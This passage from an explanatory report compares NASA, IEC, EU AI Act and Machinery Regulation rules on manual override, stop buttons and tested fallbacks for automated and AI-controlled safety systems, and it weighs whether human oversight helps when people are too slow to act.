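Crews must also be able to "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft". The exception is about the first 30 kilometres of the climb from Earth, where a small deviation could overload or overheat the rocket and a pilot could do no more than follow the computer's guidance. Choosing from a menu of options offered by the automatic guidance does not count as manual control. NASA prefers a separate control system that bypasses a faulty one. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass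 the guidance and give commands directly to the flight control system.

The rules also specify how well manual control must work. When nothing has failed, a spacecraft must earn one of the three best ratings on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how easily a craft handles. Engineers must verify in a cockpit that the displays, instruments and windows are adequate for flying by hand. Such a check could have stopped the 1997 trial at Mir, in which the pilot had no reading of distance or speed. The spacecraft must also survive at least one mistaken action by an operator, even after a part has failed, which gives some protection against a bad override. NASA recommends in its software handbook that the flight operations team take part in simulations of abnormal situations.

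Uncrewed spacecraft fall under the standard only when they work with crewed ones. An uncrewed ship that approaches astronauts must at least obey their commands to stop, continue or back away. A probe that never comes near people, such as AstroForge's, needs no override under these rules.

NASA can also waive its requirements, and it did so for manual control on Crew Dragon, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). Astronauts can steer Dragon by touchscreen, so the waiver evidently did not remove all manual control. ArcaMax reports that the capsule has always docked with the space station autonomously.

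A similar dispute now concerns the Starship lander, which SpaceX is building to carry astronauts to the Moon's surface. NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in March 2026 that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the lander meets the manual-control requirement. If they don't settle this before the critical design review, automation may become the only way to land, or SpaceX may have to make late and expensive changes. The inspector general thinks a request for another waiver is becoming more likely.

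SpaceX could point to years of Dragon cargo flights before astronauts flew in it. Starship will have no comparable record, and even 30 perfect flights would not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten, by the same reasoning used for failure-free operating hours. An uncrewed demonstration landing would add evidence about the automation but not about a pilot's ability to take over from it. NASA has agreed to review the Dragon waiver for lessons.

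### IEC and ISO/IEC standards

Regulators and customers commonly use IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, to judge whether a company has done enough about its safety instrumented systems, although neither standard is a law. IEC 61511 normally requires a way for a person to trigger the shutdown without relying on the system's own logic computer. The company must also test the whole system periodically, from the sensors to the valves.

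Regular tests are necessary because a shutdown valve can stick while it sits idle, and nobody notices until somebody needs it. If hidden faults occur at a constant low rate and each test finds and repairs them, then approximately

chance that the fallback fails when needed = hidden faults per year × years between tests / 2

A valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average has about a 1 percent chance of failing when needed if the plant tests it every year. If the plant tests it every ten years, the chance is nearly 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to an idle control loop meant to take over from an AI, or to a switch that nobody has pressed since installation.

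IEC 61511 has the strictest testing rules, but they cover a fallback that stops the process. A plant can meet the standard and still be unable to produce anything without its AI. This is mostly the owner's problem at a rubber factory, but a week-long shutdown at a water utility is an emergency even if the process stopped safely.

The standards bodies have made less progress on AI in these systems. Lundteigen reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in the safety function itself. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements. CISA and its partners note that existing international standards for AI are mostly designed for office computing. The three they list come from ETSI, a European standards body, and deal with the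 cybersecurity of models and their data.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight does not yet apply to industrial AI. The duty will cover AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists critical infrastructure among the uses covered by the delay.

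From then on, the supplier must design the AI so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority matters, since some operators at ENEOS were unsure whether they were allowed to stop the AI.

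Suppliers must test the system before they sell it, but the act does not require a utility to rehearse running without the AI unless the supplier's instructions call for it. Halting the AI also does not make the equipment safe if the AI's last command left a tank's inlet open.

The duty may also apply to fewer systems than its wording suggests. Under the new definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that AI used only for automation or optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would create such a risk. The duty would probably cover an AI that sets the chlorine dose in drinking water, but not one that schedules pumps to save electricity.

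But if the utility fits a conventional limiter that prevents a dangerous dose whatever the AI does, it could argue that a failure of the AI endangers nobody, so the oversight duty does not apply. This would reward the utility for installing the better protection, but it would also leave nobody with a duty under the act to check that staff could take over the dosing.

The European Union exempts AI that is already in use when the duty starts, unless its design changes significantly. Regardless of this exemption, suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An AI controller that a private utility installs in 2027 could therefore run for many years without being subject to the duty.

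### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and binds companies that sell machines such as industrial robots and presses in the EU. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The stop must back up other protections and cannot replace them. A manufacturer may omit it where it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any sooner. A machine whose control system can change its own behaviour by learning must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

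An outside body has to assess safety components that use machine learning before the manufacturer can sell them. The assessment concerns the machine's safety. The regulation does not require a factory to show years later that it can still work without the AI.

The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems, to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including the one on human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, machines with AI safety components are subject to the regulation's own rules but not to the AI Act's oversight duty.

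### Which rules require a tested fallback

| Rules | Whom they bind | What has to take over | What has to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in OT guidance, 2025 | Nobody; voluntary | Conventional automation or people | The AI; no set test for the fallback |
| CI Fortify, 2026 | Nobody; best practice | Vital systems running in isolation | Isolation of all vital systems, periodically |
| NASA's human-rating standard | NASA's crewed missions, unless NASA grants a waiver | The crew, or an automatic abort | Handling and cockpit instruments |
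| IEC 61511 | Plants whose regulators or customers expect it | A shutdown | The whole safety system, periodically |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | A trained person who can halt the AI | The AI, before sale |
| Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Companies that sell machines in the EU | Usually an emergency stop | The machine's safety, before sale |

Only CI Fortify calls for repeated tests of whether a service can continue, but it is voluntary. NASA's standard is the strictest binding rule on manual control, but its strength depends on how readily NASA grants waivers. The AI Act comes closest to requiring only a button and a named person, though that person must be competent and have the authority to act.

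### Oversight by people who are too slow

Critics can object that a duty of human oversight adds risk where people are too slow to help. Suppose an AI would cause two accidents in ten years if nobody intervened. Over the same period, its operator also stops it three times when nothing is wrong, and each needless stop has a one in ten chance of causing an accident. If the operator catches half of the AI's dangerous errors, the stop button prevents one accident and adds 0.3 on average. If the errors develop so fast that the operator catches only one in 20, the button prevents 0.1 accidents and still adds 0.3. These figures are illustrative, but operators do sometimes cause harm by intervening, as when those at Three Mile Island stopped the emergency pumps.

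A rule that forces designers to leave time for a person to act can also do harm. In the earlier example of a tank with a 4-metre limit, relying on an operator who needed ten minutes left three-quarters of the tank unusable. An owner under pressure to use the whole tank might still name the operator on the form but ignore the margin that gives them time to act.

NASA's standard requires a spacecraft to detect an impending rocket failure during launch and start the abort automatically, because the failure could take effect too quickly for any other response. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start an abort, since NASA expects them to have more data than the automatic system. People can therefore start an abort that the software missed, and the automatic abort doesn't have to wait for them.

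Supporters of human oversight can similarly reply that people can oversee an AI without approving every action. They can decide in advance when it may run, what limits it must obey and what takes over at those limits, then deal with slow faults themselves. The AI Act allows this because it requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it. CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop, which is harder to apply to fast equipment. Taken literally, this advice would keep AI out of control loops that need a correction every second, but conventional controllers already handle most of those well.

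This reply is convincing only if the owner has checked that the overseer has enough time to respond. Process engineers already make a similar check for shutdown equipment, because IEC 61511 requires a specified response time for each safety function. Regulators could also ask for the human overseer's response time, measured in a drill. If a fault does its damage in five minutes and the overseer needs ten, the owner would have to install an automatic fallback.
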